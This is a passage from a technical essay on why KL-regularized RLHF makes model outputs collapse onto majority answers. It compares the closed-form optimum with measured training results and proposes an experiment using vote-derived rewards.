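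With the 70/30 vote and a uniform reference, coffee's share at β = 1 reaches 69%, one point below its optimum, after about 13 units of training time. At β = 0.1, it reaches 90% after 19 units, 99% after about 225 and 99.9% after about 4,400, still below the optimum of 99.98%. If a developer stopped both runs after 13 units, the share would be 69% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1. Stopping early can therefore make a small coefficient look much less harmful than the formula implies.

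### Models too simple for the optimum

The closed-form optimum assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests what happens when it can't, using sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy's distribution over the third token depends only on the second, so it can't directly match the third token to the first.

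One easy way to satisfy the rule is to repeat the same token throughout. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the best policy that training found gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that do this. At 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of them. Under the optimum formula, all nine correct sequences would have stayed in the same proportions as in the reference, and the six non-repeating ones would have made up about 49% of the correct outputs.

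The restricted policy could have come much closer to those proportions. The paper reports another policy of the same type whose total variation distance from them was about 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the policy trained at small coefficients. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. But the closer policies produced more wrong sequences, and accuracy outweighs everything else when the coefficient is small.

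Collapse also occurred with a more flexible policy that could represent the exact optimum, which was diverse. At small KL coefficients, gradient ascent moved the policy quickly toward a single correct sequence, and the policy got stuck near it. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate coefficient substantially reduced the collapse.

### How early leads grow

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how a policy with one adjustable score per answer changes when training maximizes average reward alone. For two answers i and j,

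rate of change of log(π_i/π_j) = π_i a_i − π_j a_j,

where a, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Each answer's own probability multiplies its update, so if two answers are equally good, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Under the equation, the correct answers are at 82% and 17% when training has cut the wrong answer to 1%, and at 93% and 7% when it has cut it to 0.1%. The penalized optimum would keep the two correct answers at their original ratio of 3 to 2 for any positive KL coefficient.

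The paper calls this collapse inevitable regardless of KL regularization, but its derivation leaves the KL penalty out of the objective. If we include the penalty, −β log(π/π_ref) becomes part of each answer's reward, which lowers the advantage of answers that have become more common than under the reference. The feedback then stops at the closed-form optimum. At a small β this correction is weak, so a run that ends soon after reaching high accuracy can keep most of the imbalance.

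*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO. Its mathematical model leaves out the KL penalty at first, and in that version the correct answer that starts with the highest probability eventually gets all of it. Real training also uses small samples, so another answer can take the lead by chance. This could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number 2 although the base model preferred 1.

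An experiment in the *Expected Return* paper shows the feedback in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A random choice among all 42 paths would lead to the second destination 17% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training, but nearly all of its final paths led to the first, even with an entropy bonus.

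The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the policy currently gives that answer. Training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If a developer used vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3 as the rewards for coffee and tea, the policy would settle at 70/30 without any KL penalty. However, the method has to estimate how common each answer is from a small group of samples, which is harder when there are many possible answers.

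### Gradients that optimize something else

Training can also miss the optimum because the code doesn't follow the gradient of the stated objective. Exact KL divergence requires a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from sampled ones. Shah and colleagues compare two estimates. One is the plain log ratio, log(π/π_ref). The other is ρ − 1 − log ρ, with ρ = π_ref/π, which has the same average but usually varies less. Developers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the training loss:

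| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages to zero, some runs unstable |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

These results come from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Only the version with the log ratio in the reward optimizes the objective behind the closed-form formula. It also produced better models than the other stable version. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions.

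The other stable version is the usual one in GRPO. It has the same gradient as forward KL, calculated one token at a time. If the answer is a single token, coffee or tea, the policy should settle at the forward-KL optimum, which at β = 0.1 leaves tea with 5.6% of the outputs instead of 0.02%. Two developers who both report a coefficient of 0.1 may therefore be training toward very different policies.

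### Runs with different coefficients

Researchers noticed that RLHF makes responses less diverse before they could explain why. A standard citation for this finding is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023). More recent experiments vary the KL coefficient, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, was about to decline. They then continued training from this best version, using it as the reference model, with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With coefficients up to 0.1, the score still fell, but later than without a penalty. With a coefficient of 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Results were similar with two estimates of the penalty, one of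 which an earlier paper had shown to have an unbiased gradient.

Under the formula, accuracy should improve somewhat even at β = 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, that would raise a success rate of 50% to 73%, and one of 10% to 23%. Standardizing rewards as GRPO does would widen the reward gap and raise both figures. The lack of progress on AIME therefore suggests that training hadn't reached the optimum, or that gains on the training problems didn't carry over to new ones.

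Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at smaller coefficients to policies that collapse onto a few shortcuts. As evidence, they report that raising β greatly reduced the policy's standard KL divergence from the reference but had much less effect on forward KL, which is high when the policy drops responses that the reference would give. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because forward KL also rises when the policy rightly drops wrong answers. For a problem the reference solves half the time, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 has a forward KL of 4.3 and a standard KL of 0.69, although it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions to one another. At β = 1, forward KL is 0.12 and standard KL is 0.11.

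Shah and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.05 to 1 lowered scores in both stable versions. This fits the view that a coefficient of 1 keeps a model too close to its reference on tasks with right answers. It doesn't show how the coefficient affects divided opinions, because whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on people's preferences.

The closest quantitative agreement with the formula so far comes from a small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, who knew the rewards and reference probabilities exactly. The model's preferred answer flipped at a coefficient close to the predicted one.

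### Training with entropy alone

With a uniform reference, the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, so training with only an entropy bonus puts the ideal case into practice. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) applied this method to two Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the models' summaries to the dataset's reference summaries.

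On the model with 1 billion parameters, a learning rate that works well for ordinary RLHF led to overoptimization at every entropy weight tested, with the reward rising while the summaries got worse. Lowering the learning rate tenfold gave win rates of about 50–55%, compared with 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with an entropy weight of zero also reached about 50%, so most of the gain came from training at the lower learning rate rather than from the entropy bonus.

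The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at both learning rates tested, including one that was a twentieth of the rate at which ordinary RLHF worked. None of these runs beat the model they started from. Restricting the size of each PPO update didn't help either. Entropy rose in the overoptimized runs, which suggests that the bonus rewarded the drift into poor text.

We would expect this failure from the formula, because with a uniform reference only the reward makes gibberish unlikely. Training toward such an optimum moves the policy away from fluent language, and a low learning rate only delays this. The experiment isn't an exact test of preference matching, though, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by response length. The entropy of a 50-token summary therefore had only a fiftieth of the stated weight.

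### Measured shares on opinion questions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of collapse on opinions. Xiao and colleagues summarize it as finding that the models' answers were often highly skewed toward the dominant view, with more than 99% of the probability on one option.

A trained model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time could do so because of a small KL coefficient or because it was already one-sided before preference training. With a calibrated reward and a uniform reference, a 61.3% majority produces a 99% share at β = 0.1. At β = 1, a 70% majority produces that share only if the reference already gives the majority answer 97.7% of the time. To tell these causes apart, we need the answer shares from before and after training and the votes used in training.

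Newer experiments, such as Slocum and colleagues' test on political statements, measure variety more often than vote shares. More varied answers could be closer to a population's views or further from them. If 90% of people agree on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer overstates the majority's share by 10 percentage points, while a model that splits its answers evenly understates it by 40.

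### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test could use a few hundred questions of taste or opinion, each with two one-word answers. If each answer is a single token, researchers can read its exact probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples, and differences in length and wording don't affect the result. For each question, they would need votes from a large group of people and each answer's probability under the reference model. The set should include questions where the reference model favors the majority's answer and others where it favors the minority's, so that researchers can separate the reference model's influence from that of the votes.

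Researchers should first compute the reward directly from the votes, setting the reward gap to their log-odds, so that reward-model errors can't affect the result. They would then train policies at several KL coefficients (β), such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, including the log ratio in the reward so that the gradient is correct. At β = 0.1, they would learn most from votes between 51% and 60%, where the predicted output shares with a uniform reference range from 60% to 98%. For larger majorities, the predicted shares are so close to 100% that training would take very long to reach them.

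To check for convergence, each run should have a twin that starts from a policy favouring the opposite answer but has the same reference in its penalty. If both runs end at the same probabilities, the starting point no longer matters. The final step is to fit one equation across all the questions at each coefficient:

log-odds of the policy = a × log-odds of the reference + b × log-odds of the vote.

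The formula implies that a = 1 and b = 1/β. Repeating the experiment with a reward model trained on the same votes would then show what the fitted reward adds:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| a = 1 and b = 1/β with both rewards | The policy is at the optimum, so β and the reference determine the shares |
| b is larger than 1/β only with the trained reward model | The fitted reward gaps are too large |
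| a is above 1 only with the trained reward model | The reward model favours familiar answers more than the voters do |
| The twin runs end at different probabilities | Training hasn't reached the optimum, or the model can't represent it |

Xiao and colleagues already calculated the preferences of the policy, the reference model and the reward model between paired responses. A first version of this test could reuse their public code to score the same pairs under all three models, then fit the equation with the reward gap in place of the vote's log-odds.
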